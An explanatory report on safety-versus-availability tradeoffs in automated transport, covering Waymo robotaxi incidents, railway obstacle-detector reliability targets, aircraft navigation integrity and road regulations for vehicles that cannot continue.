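If each of 1,000 vehicles asks for help every 2 hours and each request takes 2 minutes, the answer is 1,000 × 2 / 120, or about 17 people. An operator needs more than 17, because requests arrive unevenly. A standard queueing formula, which assumes that requests arrive at random and vary widely in length, gives these waits:

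| Helpers on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 91% | 5.4 minutes |
| 18 | 67% | 1 minute |
| 20 | 34% | 12 seconds |
| 25 | 4% | 0.6 seconds |

Eight extra people nearly eliminate the wait on an ordinary day. They make little difference if a shared cause, such as a power cut or a snowstorm, raises requests tenfold. Answering every request promptly would then keep about 167 people busy.

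Only 25 helpers would be able to answer 750 requests an hour. Each moving vehicle now makes five requests an hour, so the helpers could keep only 150 vehicles moving. If vehicles stop while they wait, more than half of the fleet would be stationary within 15 minutes, and about 850 vehicles eventually would be. After the cause had passed, the helpers would need nearly two hours to clear the backlog, unless the software cancelled requests that no longer mattered.

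An operator could keep 167 people ready, but on most days nearly all of them would have nothing to do. It may be cheaper to have one helper answer many vehicles at once, for example by confirming that the signals along a street are out and sending that answer to every car there. The operator can also take vehicles off the road before they need help, while they can still reach a parking space.

### The San Francisco power cut

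On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped at intersections with their hazard lights flashing and did not cross, while others stopped in the middle, where drivers had to swerve around them.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but occasionally ask a person to confirm that this is the safest choice. The power cut caused a spike in these requests, and the backlog delayed the answers. In some cases the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service, ordered its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

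Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most of the requests may have been unnecessary. But this figure includes only successful crossings. Waymo did not say how many requests the cars made, how long they waited or how many helpers were on duty, so outsiders cannot calculate the staffing it would have needed. Even one 2-minute request for every 20 crossings would have meant 350 requests and nearly 12 hours of work.

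Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment and found them effective in smaller outages. At the request rates above, a tenfold surge in requests keeps about 17 helpers busy for a fleet of 100 vehicles and about 170 for a fleet of 1,000. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, also pointed out that robotaxis were blocking each other, so some had to move before others could. Helpers who treat each car as a separate case may struggle to clear a jam like this.

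Waymo's remedy was to give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". This is better than loosening a threshold just because the helpers are busy. If a car knows that the area has no power, a dark signal is much more likely to be a real outage than a perception error, so there is less to confirm. But other drivers at the intersection are still as hard to predict, so the car may still need help.

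### Whether stopping is safe

A train can usually stop safely because the signalling system holds back the trains behind it and nobody has to steer around it. The main exceptions are places where passengers cannot stay, such as a tunnel filling with smoke. A long stop also becomes dangerous if passengers lose patience and climb down onto the track.

A car that stops in a live lane may cause a crash behind it or delay an ambulance. Rules for automated road vehicles require a stable final state, called a minimal risk condition, but some stops can be far safer than others. If the nearest safe place is 200 metres away, a car travelling at 5 m/s needs 40 seconds to reach it and must still sense the road ahead during that time. A simpler backup, such as a laser scanner that detects only free space, may be enough at that speed. If the same fault disables the backup too, the car has to stop where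 it is.

Measures to keep a stopped car from blocking others can be dangerous. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that correctly stopped or slowed for a school bus with its red lights flashing, then moved on too early. The software had a feature meant to keep the cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. An August 2025 update changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, and it began to classify a waiting car as blocking the bus.

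The school bus recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. Its corrected software prioritized staying stopped for the bus over getting out of the way. In November 2026, Claims Journal reported that NHTSA was investigating whether the fix had failed, because most of the known violations had happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix.

An aeroplane cannot stop in flight. If it loses the runway's position on approach, it can switch to another navigation system or climb away and try again, but each new attempt uses fuel. A drone with rotors can hover until its battery runs low.

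### Choosing a landing site for a drone

Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor for a drone that has lost track of its position over a city and has to land. The system works as follows:

1. The drone photographs the ground and reduces the image's resolution to save computing time.
2. A model labels every pixel as building, road, car, tree, low vegetation, human or background.
3. The software looks for circular areas without any forbidden pixels, in this case buildings and roads, and ranks them by how hazardous their contents are.
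4. The monitor examines each candidate again at full resolution and rejects it if it finds a forbidden pixel.
5. The drone flies to the least hazardous remaining site. If there is none, it stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is.

The test used 70 aerial images and five altered versions of each, with changes such as fog and motion blur, for a total of 420. The researchers scored the monitor first on whether it recognised bad candidate sites, and then on the safety of the site the drone chose. They left out availability cost because safety is the only purpose of an emergency landing.

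| Scored on | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising bad sites | 0.805 | 0.195 | 1.000 |
| The site finally chosen | 0.108 | 0.212 | 0.320 |

The monitor looks much worse in the second row because only that score includes the harm done when the monitor rejects a good site and leaves the drone with a worse one.

The two safety gains use different scales, however, so the fall from 0.805 to 0.108 overstates the difference. The first pair of scores adds up to 1, which suggests 0.805 is the share of bad sites the monitor caught. In the second row, the total hazard was 0.320 without the monitor, which reduced it by 0.108, or 34%. A fairer comparison is therefore 81% with 34%.

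The result also shows why no single rejection threshold can be right for every landing. Suppose the best site has a safety score of 0.9 if it is safe and 0 if it is not, and let p be the chance that it is unsafe. Its expected score is 0.9 × (1 − p). If another site has an expected score of 0.8, the drone should reject the first one when p is above 11%. If the only alternative is a parachute drop with an expected score of 0.27, it should reject the site only when p is above 70%. The monitor in the experiment applied the same test to every site, whatever the alternative.

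### Excess caution, wrong action and breakdown

News reports often describe robotaxi incidents as if they were all the same problem, but the right remedy depends on the cause:

| Incident | Type of failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Dark traffic lights, December 2025 | Excess caution, then too few helpers | Fewer requests, shared answers, earlier parking |
| Flat batteries in a traffic jam, July 2026 | Breakdown | More energy in reserve and faster recovery |
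| Closed freeway lanes, 2026 | Wrong action | Better recognition of closures, or no freeway driving |

After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic in San Francisco's Presidio district. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that some ran out of power and needed towing, and that nobody was hurt. According to Trock's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (2026), Waymo's staff and the fire department took several hours to reach and remove the cars. Barmann's *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (2026) reported that the city's mayor later contacted the state about the cars' part in the congestion.

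The designer can treat energy as part of the fallback, since changing a perception threshold would not restart a car with a flat battery. If the computers, sensors and air conditioning of a waiting car draw 3 kW, for example, 10 kWh lasts a little over three hours. The car should park or leave a jam while it still has enough energy to do so.

It is less clear why the other cars stood still. Witnesses saw some stationary for as long as 20 minutes, but a car with a flat battery looks the same from the outside as one waiting for traffic or a remote helper. Only the operator's logs can distinguish these causes. A Waymo also took a wrong action that evening when it drove over a lit firework with a passenger on board. Trock reported that this car and an empty one caught fire.

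In the closed-lane incidents, the cars were not cautious enough and kept driving when they should have stopped or stayed out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cars that entered freeway construction zones that spring, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Phoenix cars drove past ramp closure signs without recognising them. The Bay Area cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane, either because they did not recognise the work zone or because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

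Waymo's remedy used two of the milder fallbacks. The cars would slow down if they detected that they might be in a construction zone, and remote helpers could do more for a car that had entered one. Waymo also improved how its cars recognized construction zones and handled closures it knew about in advance. All of its driverless cars had the new software by 29 June.

The problem returned in the autumn. Waymo recorded eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. As Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports from the recall notice, the company updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, and three cars drove into a coned-off area a few days later. Rivers gives the date as 9 November. (Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates a similar entry by three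 cars on Highway 101 to 5 November, so either there were two such events or one of the dates is wrong.)

From 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. One of the state's reasons was that a car had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles during a traffic break (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*), when police weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all its markets. This was its second freeway halt in California that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

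The closed-lane recall covered all 4,488 vehicles in the fleet, and at the end of November Waymo still had no permanent fix. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. Passengers lost the faster routes, but the cars continued to run on other roads.

Slowing down and calling for help can prevent such incidents only if the car detects a possible problem. If it classifies a closed lane as open without registering any uncertainty, a stricter uncertainty threshold might not have helped. Keeping the cars off freeways is a reliable fallback for this fault because it works whether or not they detect the closure, but it also rules out every freeway journey they would have completed safely.

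## Judging whether a design is acceptable in rail, air and road transport

Regulators have to decide whether a vehicle's remaining errors are acceptable, and whether the loss of service needed to avoid other errors is acceptable too. They do this differently for rail, air and road. Railways have a legal limit on dangerous failures and mostly leave punctuality to contracts. Satellite navigation for aircraft has separate numerical targets for wrong positions, interruptions in positioning and missing positions. Road rules describe what a vehicle must do when it cannot continue, but not how often that may happen.

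### Hazard rates and service targets on the railway

European railway engineers manage reliability, availability, maintainability and safety together under the standard EN 50126. Reliability and maintainability determine availability. If a detection unit breaks down every 1,000 hours and takes 2 hours to repair, it is available about 99.8% of the time. EN 50126 treats safety and availability as linked because a badly handled conflict between them can spoil the whole system. It sets no figure for either, and the railway company chooses the availability target, usually in its contract with the supplier.

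This calculation should include false stops, even though nothing has broken. If the same unit stops the train unnecessarily every 10 hours, and each stop takes 6 minutes to clear, the false stops cause about five times as much lost service time as the breakdowns.

Safety targets come from EU law. Europe's Rail's *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2025), from the EU's rail research partnership, applies them to software that replaces the train driver. If a technical failure could directly kill many people, the limit is 10⁻⁹ failures an hour, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous running. If it could kill a very small number, the limit is 10⁻⁷, or one in about 1,140 years. Engineers call such a limit a tolerable hazard rate when it applies to a dangerous situation, and a tolerable functional failure rate when it applies to one function. The rate determines the function's safety integrity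 level (SIL), which sets how rigorously engineers have to develop it:

| Tolerable failures an hour | Level |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 |
| 10⁻⁵ or more | Basic integrity |

The limit for a function can be relaxed if something else prevents the accident. A train whose holding brake fails at a station rolls away only if the track slopes. If a barrier stops 99 out of 100 failures from causing an accident, a limit of 10⁻⁹ becomes 10⁻⁷, and the function drops from SIL 4 to SIL 2. The barrier must be fully independent of the function. Engineers designed many existing barriers for trains with drivers, so Europe's Rail had to reassess how well they would work without a driver.

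The analysis covers what happens if each output is missing, unwanted, early, late or incorrect. A withheld output therefore counts as a possible hazard. This matters most for outputs that are dangerous to withhold, such as a braking command.

Assessors also cannot judge a perception model without knowing what the train does with its outputs. In *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*, Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues from the French rail safety authority give the example of a camera system that labels whatever is ahead as a human, an animal, a tree, a rock, smoke or nothing. The train brakes for the first four, so confusing a tree with a rock does no harm. For smoke, it accelerates to the maximum permitted speed to get clear of the fire. Braking whenever the label is uncertain would therefore be the wrong fallback if the object were smoke. The French authority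 authorises the whole vehicle and would not approve the model on its own.

### Proving a rate of one in ten million hours

Suppose a system has a constant failure rate λ per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without a failure is e^(−λn). If n hours pass without one, the engineer can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate for which this chance is below 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = 3.0 / n

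Zero failures in n hours therefore supports a failure rate of about 3/n per hour. The last column below assumes 1,000 vehicles that each run 5,000 hours a year.

| Rate to be shown | Hours without a failure | Time for 1,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ an hour | 300,000 | 3 weeks |
| 10⁻⁷ an hour | 30 million | 6 years |
| 10⁻⁹ an hour | 3 billion | 600 years |

A single failure raises the test time needed to demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁷ from 30 million hours to about 47 million. A system with a true rate of exactly 10⁻⁷ would have only a 5% chance of completing 30 million hours without a failure. To have an even chance, it would need a true rate of about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸, less than a quarter of the target. If the developers change the model during the test, the earlier hours may no longer count.

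Boucault and colleagues expect the safety case for a learned model to rest partly on statistics, since a formal proof of its accuracy seems out of reach. They list the number of tests needed as an open question.

Engineers usually split the accident rate into parts rather than test it directly. They estimate how often a dangerous situation arises, how often the system fails to deal with it, and how often the other barriers also fail. Each part needs much less testing than the overall rate would. But multiplying the parts is valid only if they are independent, or if each is measured under conditions where the others have already failed.

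### An obstacle detector for freight trains

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) took this approach in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight*. GoA 4 is the highest grade of automation, with no staff on the train. The hazard is that the system reports a clear track when there is an obstacle. They set the tolerable rate for this hazard at 10⁻⁷ per hour, because a freight train hitting an obstacle endangers fewer people than a passenger train would.

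The detector has three modules, each with one channel that uses a neural network and another that uses conventional image processing. Two differently trained networks would also be allowed. A module reports an obstacle if either of its channels does. A final voter brakes the train unless all three modules report a clear track, so the train continues only when all six channels report one.

The calculation goes as follows:

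1. An obstacle or a degraded image, such as one taken in dense fog, arises twice in 24 hours, or 1/12 times an hour.
2. Each channel misses it with a probability of 4%. Gleirscher and colleagues judge that neither type of channel can yet get below 2%.
3. If the two channels fail independently, a module misses it with a probability of 0.04², or 0.16%.
4. If the three modules also fail independently, the whole system misses it with a probability of 0.0016³, or about 4 in a billion.

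| Design | Probability of a miss | Hazards an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 4% | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| One module | 0.16% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Three modules | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Three modules, with 1 obstacle in 100,000 that every channel misses | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ |

(The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ for one module, which does not match its own inputs. The final result is unaffected.)

The rate in the third row is almost 300 times lower than the target. Even if each channel missed 10% of obstacles, the rate would be 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ and the design would still pass. The rate in the fourth row, which is not in the paper, is eight times the target, so the design fails. The design passes only if all six channels miss the same obstacle at most about once in 830,000 obstacles, and a single train would take more than 1,100 years to meet that many.

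The result therefore depends almost entirely on the channels failing independently, which the networks in the Florence image tests clearly did not do. Mixing learned and conventional channels should help, but six channels that all use cameras may well miss the same things, such as a dark object against a dark background.

Gleirscher and colleagues propose testing whether the two channels are independent by identifying the pixels each relied on and applying a chi-squared test, a standard check for a statistical relationship. If the channels rely on related pixels, the developers retrain the network. The test could reveal an obvious similarity, but it can't show that shared misses are rarer than one in 830,000. Showing that directly would take about 2.5 million independent obstacle images with no shared misses.

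Their test for unknown types of obstacle has a similar limit. The method comes from the coupon collector's problem of how many packets someone must buy to collect every card in a set. Engineers sort the images that a network recognises as obstacles into classes and draw random images until every class has appeared. They then work out how many more images they would need to be likely to find an extra class that the network misses. If that class makes up one in a million obstacle images, they need about 3 million images for a 95% chance of seeing it, so the 3/n rule applies here too.

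The paper gives no availability figure, and its model could not be used to estimate the effect of false alarms on availability because it simulates only obstacles and degraded images, never a clear track. The architecture is bound to be sensitive to false alarms. If each of the six channels independently reported an obstacle on 4% of clear images, at least one would do so on 22% of them. The designer would have to make the system wait for an alarm to persist over several images, which would delay braking for real obstacles.

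The train could also lose a lot of service to correct stops. If fog or dirty cameras caused most of the two daily events, and each stop took 15 minutes to clear, the train would lose about 2% of the day.

Gleirscher and colleagues limit their claim to freight trains running at up to 120 km/h, because they found no reliable failure figures for camera-based detection on faster trains. The signalling system must also keep other trains out of the way, and the sensors must detect when their images are too poor to use. EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related railway electronics, allows engineers to take credit for redundancy against random hardware faults but not against errors a model has learned. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore propose certifying the detector under ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products.

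### The 1% target for regional trains

The safety experts in safe.trAIn, a German research project on driverless regional trains, instead limited the probability that the system fails when it is needed. They chose this target because a regional train meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year, according to the project's final report (*Schlussbericht*). They derived a limit of 1% and defined the probability as one minus recall, where recall is the share of real obstacles that the system detects.

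This target is much easier to test. If the system detects every obstacle in about 300 independent scenarios, the engineer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1%. If it misses one, the same confidence requires about 475 scenarios. The scenarios have to represent the obstacles that trains meet, which is the difficult part.

To compare the target with an hourly rate, suppose a train runs 5,000 hours a year and meets one dangerous obstacle in that time. Missing 1% of such obstacles gives 2 × 10⁻⁶ misses an hour, 20 times the limit in the freight study. The target would match that limit if the train met an obstacle only once in 20 years. safe.trAIn equates its target with SIL 2. In EN 61508, the general standard for functional safety, 1% is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2 for a function that is rarely needed.

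Experts have not agreed on one safety integrity level (SIL) for such functions. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) reports earlier work that assigned levels from SIL 1 to SIL 3, with SIL 3 only in exceptional cases.

The 1% target is meant to make the system as good as a human driver, and safe.trAIn cites a 1993 thesis that put the driver's error probability at 1%. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) argues that human performance is a legally legitimate source of such targets, and draws on simulator studies to measure it. But a driver's performance can be defined in more than one way. Thomas and Conrad cite recent research finding that drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles even in good visibility.

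The 1% and 30% figures can both be right, because an attentive driver may still see an obstacle too late. A train braking at 0.8 m/s² from 100 km/h needs about 480 metres to stop. If a fallen tree becomes visible at 300 metres, the train will hit it at about 60 km/h however good the detector is. A system with 99% recall will therefore prevent fewer than 99% of collisions, and a test report should state whether its figures include obstacles that became visible too late for the train to stop.

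Recall also doesn't measure false alarms, so a detector that flagged every image and kept the train in the station could meet the 1% target. False alarms can easily outnumber real obstacles. At ten images a second, the train in the example processes 180 million images a year. If one in a million independently triggered a false stop, there would be 180 false stops for each real obstacle.

Thomas and Conrad list avoiding unjustified emergency braking as a typical safety goal for such systems, alongside detecting people and dangerous objects. The braking goal makes sense because hard braking can injure standing passengers. In *safe.trAIn*, a set of slides presented at a transport conference, Zeller (2025) names only two safety objectives, protecting people on the track and protecting passengers on the train.

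The project took some steps that should reduce false alarms. It divided the area around the train into three zones. The system watches objects in the outermost zone without reacting, prepares to react to those in the middle zone, and reacts immediately to those in or next to the train's path. The operator can also list objects that need no reaction. However, the developers dropped a planned analysis of reliability, availability and maintainability because the sensors would vary too much between routes and operators. The project therefore set a limit on missed obstacles but none on lost service.

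A monitor that flags unfamiliar objects could add many false stops. The project developed one called PROWL, which compares parts of an image with stored examples of the objects it expects. In a demonstration, it flagged a shopping cart and a signal box, neither of which was among those objects. To keep trains from stopping at every signal box, the developers would have to add examples of such objects or make the monitor ignore those outside the train's path.

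In *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) describe what the project achieved. It identified 22 ways in which machine learning could undermine safety and found suitable evidence to address many of them. It could not show that it had dealt with four that matter for withholding outputs:

- differences between synthetic and real images
- unreliable results in rare situations
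- uncertainty in the model's outputs
- changes in the data over time

The architecture was designed to pass uncertainty estimates from the detectors to the software that combines their outputs, but the developers implemented this only partly. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn* reports that the technical inspection bodies in the project assessed the safety case as a concept. Their assessment is an important step towards approval, but it is not evidence that a particular detector meets the 1% target.

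Future rail targets will probably have to include availability. According to the railway engineering journal Eisenbahningenieur (2025), obstacle sensors must perform at least as well as a human driver, which demands long range and high availability in different conditions. A complete specification might require at least 99% recall, at most one false stop in 1,000 hours, and a stated share of the timetable that the train can run without help.

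### Integrity, continuity and availability in aircraft navigation

Aircraft navigation has had such a specification for decades. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets separate requirements for satellite navigation. For the more demanding approaches with vertical guidance, they are:

| Property | Meaning | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | No dangerously wrong position without a timely warning | At most 2 × 10⁻⁷ failures per approach, with a warning within 6 seconds |
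| Continuity | No unplanned interruption once the approach has begun | At most 8 × 10⁻⁶ interruptions in any 15 seconds |
| Availability | The service meets its other requirements when it is needed | 99% to 99.999% of the time, depending on the location and traffic |

Integrity limits the wrong outputs that the system releases, while availability and continuity both concern missing outputs. If the signal is unavailable before the approach begins, the crew can choose another type of approach or another airport. Continuity concerns loss of the signal during the approach, which may force the crew to climb away near the ground. For an approach lasting 150 seconds, the continuity limit allows about one interruption in 12,500 approaches.

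The receiver doesn't know its actual error, so it calculates a protection level, a bound that the error should almost never exceed. It then compares this with the alert limit, which is the largest error that the approach can tolerate. For vertical errors, satellite-based augmentation systems use:

protection level = 5.33 × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the vertical error. A normally distributed error exceeds 5.33 standard deviations, in either direction, about once in 10 million times. With an alert limit of 35 metres, the result is:

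| σ | Protection level | Decision | Chance that the error exceeds 35 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 21.3 m | Release | Negligible |
| 6 m | 32.0 m | Release | 5 in a billion |
| 7 m | 37.3 m | Withhold | 1 in 1.7 million |
| 10 m | 53.3 m | Withhold | 1 in 2,100 |

At σ = 7 metres, nearly all the positions that the receiver withholds would have been good enough. It withholds them because the integrity limit allows so few errors. A better satellite signal reduces σ and so improves availability without weakening the limit.

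A designer can also trade availability for continuity. Suppose the aircraft begins an approach only if σ is at most 5 metres, which gives a protection level of 26.7 metres. If σ then rises to 6 metres, the protection level is still within the alert limit and the approach continues. The stricter starting rule cancels some approaches that would have succeeded, but more of the cancellations happen before the approach begins, when the crew has more options. Designers of a driverless shuttle could likewise require more confidence to leave a stop than to continue to the next one.

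### Carrying the method over to cameras

Satellite receivers can also detect faulty measurements by checking whether the measurements agree. A receiver has four unknowns (its three coordinates and its clock error), so four satellites are enough to calculate a position. A fifth satellite provides a check, because if no single position fits all five measurements, at least one must be wrong. This method is called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM).

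In 2025, Romeo Valentin, Sydney Katz, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues adapted RAIM to a vision-based landing system. Their network finds known points on the runway in a camera image and estimates the uncertainty of each. The software calculates the aircraft's position from these points and rejects the result if the points are inconsistent with each other.

In a simplified example, four runway corners give eight image coordinates, and the aircraft's position and attitude have six unknowns, which leaves two spare measurements. The monitor finds the position and attitude that best fit the coordinates, divides each remaining error by its standard deviation, and sums the squares. If the errors are normally distributed and their standard deviations are correct, the chance that a good image scores above a threshold T is e^(−T/2). A threshold of 13.8 therefore rejects one good image in 1,000, and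 a threshold of 23.0 rejects one in 100,000. An image scoring 20 would be rejected at the first threshold and accepted at the second.

This gives the designer a false-rejection rate in advance, which few other monitors provide. But the rate is right only if the network's uncertainty estimates are accurate. The check also misses errors that are consistent with each other. If the network finds all four corners of the wrong runway, they may fit together well enough to pass.

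Continuity depends heavily on the timing of rejections. In Dario and colleagues' tests of runway monitors, the box monitor withheld 10.6% of ordinary images. Suppose an aircraft takes ten images a second and can continue safely through gaps of less than one second, so only ten rejections in a row interrupt the approach. If rejections were independent, the expected number of interruptions in 15 seconds would be about 2 × 10⁻⁸, far below ICAO's limit. If each rejection had a 50% chance of being followed by another, it would be about 0.016, nearly 2,000 times the limit. The test used separate images, so we can't determine from it which figure is closer to reality.

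In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, asks applicants to monitor whether a model's inputs are within the specified operating conditions and its outputs within the specified performance limits. The paper does not set a standard rejection rate, because the acceptable rate depends on what the model is for. Aircraft safety assessments rate the loss of a function separately from misleading information, so a monitor that withholds wrong position estimates may make the failure less severe. The designer still has to show that the crew or another system can cope without those estimates.

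### What road rules require without an output

UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's continuous attention. When the driver must take over, the system issues a request. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. It slows down with its hazard lights on, generally at no more than 4 m/s². After a severe failure, it may begin the manoeuvre at once. Manufacturers also need a strategy, such as lowering the speed or preventing the driver from switching the system on, for conditions that shorten the sensors' range.

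The ten-second rule limits how much output the system can lose. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, the car travels about 360 metres in 10 seconds and another 160 metres while it brakes. The system must therefore perceive the road well enough to drive for more than half a kilometre after it requests that the driver take over. A monitor that withheld every output after the request would make this impossible unless a backup took over.

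EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires fully automated vehicles to recognise when they are about to leave their operational design domain and to bring themselves to a minimal risk condition if they can't continue. It gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative acceptance level. A large fleet could gather evidence that it meets this level fairly quickly. If Waymo's 4,488 cars each drove for 10 hours a day, they would complete 30 million hours in under two years. But a manufacturer needs approval before it has such a fleet, so the first safety case has to rely on simulation, track tests and supervised driving.

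The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government is bringing into force in stages, requires safety principles that aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. An authorised vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally. The legal requirement could make some forms of excess caution a regulatory matter, since blocking a road unnecessarily can be an offence. The vehicle must also be able to respond safely if a person does not respond to a request to take over.

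In the United States, NHTSA regulates automated driving mainly through vehicle equipment standards, crash reports and recalls. States decide where driverless cars may operate. A California law that took effect in July 2026 directly addresses obstruction by letting emergency services tell a company to keep its cars out of an area. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The police can also issue a notice to the company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law.

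| Rules | Main requirement when the vehicle cannot continue | Minimum availability |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Ask the driver, then perform a minimum risk manoeuvre | None |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Reach a minimal risk condition | None |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Deal safely with an unanswered request to take over | None |
| US federal rules | No specific fallback standard for driverless cars | None |
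| California | Reach a minimal risk condition and respond to emergency instructions | None |

A car that stopped safely every half hour could in principle meet all these fallback requirements. Passengers would soon stop using it, but commercial pressure doesn't protect the drivers stuck behind it. Regulators have mostly dealt with that harm after it occurs, as with the robotaxi stoppages in San Francisco. Limiting how many minutes a company's stopped vehicles can block traffic per 1,000 hours of driving would address the harm more directly than requiring a minimum availability, and would still let the company keep its cars parked in bad weather.

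### Whether lost service is a safety cost

Passengers who lose a service may switch to a more dangerous one. If so, withholding outputs could cause deaths that no safety analysis of the vehicle would include.

The US aviation regulator, the FAA, relied on this argument in 2005 when it decided not to require separate child seats for under-twos on aircraft. Families would have had to buy another ticket, and the FAA expected some of them to drive instead, which is more dangerous. The NTSB wanted the requirement and disputed that it would lead to more deaths on the road. Both agencies accepted that switching to driving could matter in principle, but they disagreed on how many families would switch.

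Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a research institute, made a related argument about automated cars in 2017. They calculated that, in most scenarios, introducing the cars when they were only slightly safer than human drivers would save more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect. On this view, every journey for which a safer automated car is unavailable becomes more dangerous, because a person will probably drive instead.

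Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that making a company's cars safer on average does not justify shifting risk onto pedestrians or other vulnerable people, or excuse negligent driving. Releasing more of a model's doubtful outputs to keep a service running could shift risk in this way.

Rail regulation in Europe also ignores passengers who switch to other forms of transport. Boucault and colleagues describe its basic principle as maintaining the safety of the railway system over time. A passenger who gives up on an unreliable train and dies on the road does not count against the railway. Yet Zeller presents driverless trains as a way to move people from private to public transport, mainly to reduce emissions. It is inconsistent to count that shift as a benefit of the technology but ignore the opposite shift when the trains keep stopping.

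To estimate the size of the effect roughly, suppose a regional railway runs 1,000 trains a day, each carrying 100 passengers for 30 km, and that driving causes 3 more deaths per billion passenger-kilometres than taking the train. If false alarms make the railway cancel 5% of its trains, and a fifth of the affected passengers drive instead, each in their own car, they will drive about 11 million extra kilometres a year. This would cause about 0.03 extra deaths a year, or one every 30 years.

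Lasting changes in habit matter more. If 5% of all passengers give up the train for good because of the cancellations, they drive about 55 million kilometres a year, and the figure rises to 0.16 deaths a year, or about one every six years. Occasional short stops would have a much smaller effect, because passengers already on the train can't switch.

The railway could compare these figures with the deaths that its monitor prevents. If the monitor prevents one death a year, cancelling 5% of trains is still justified on safety grounds, even with the lasting loss of passengers. If it prevents one every 20 years, the lasting loss would outweigh the benefit. The estimate of who switches is far less certain than the detector's measured error rate, so it is a weak basis for relaxing a safety limit and a better reason to spend money on a more accurate detector or a replacement bus, which can restore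 service without releasing more wrong outputs.
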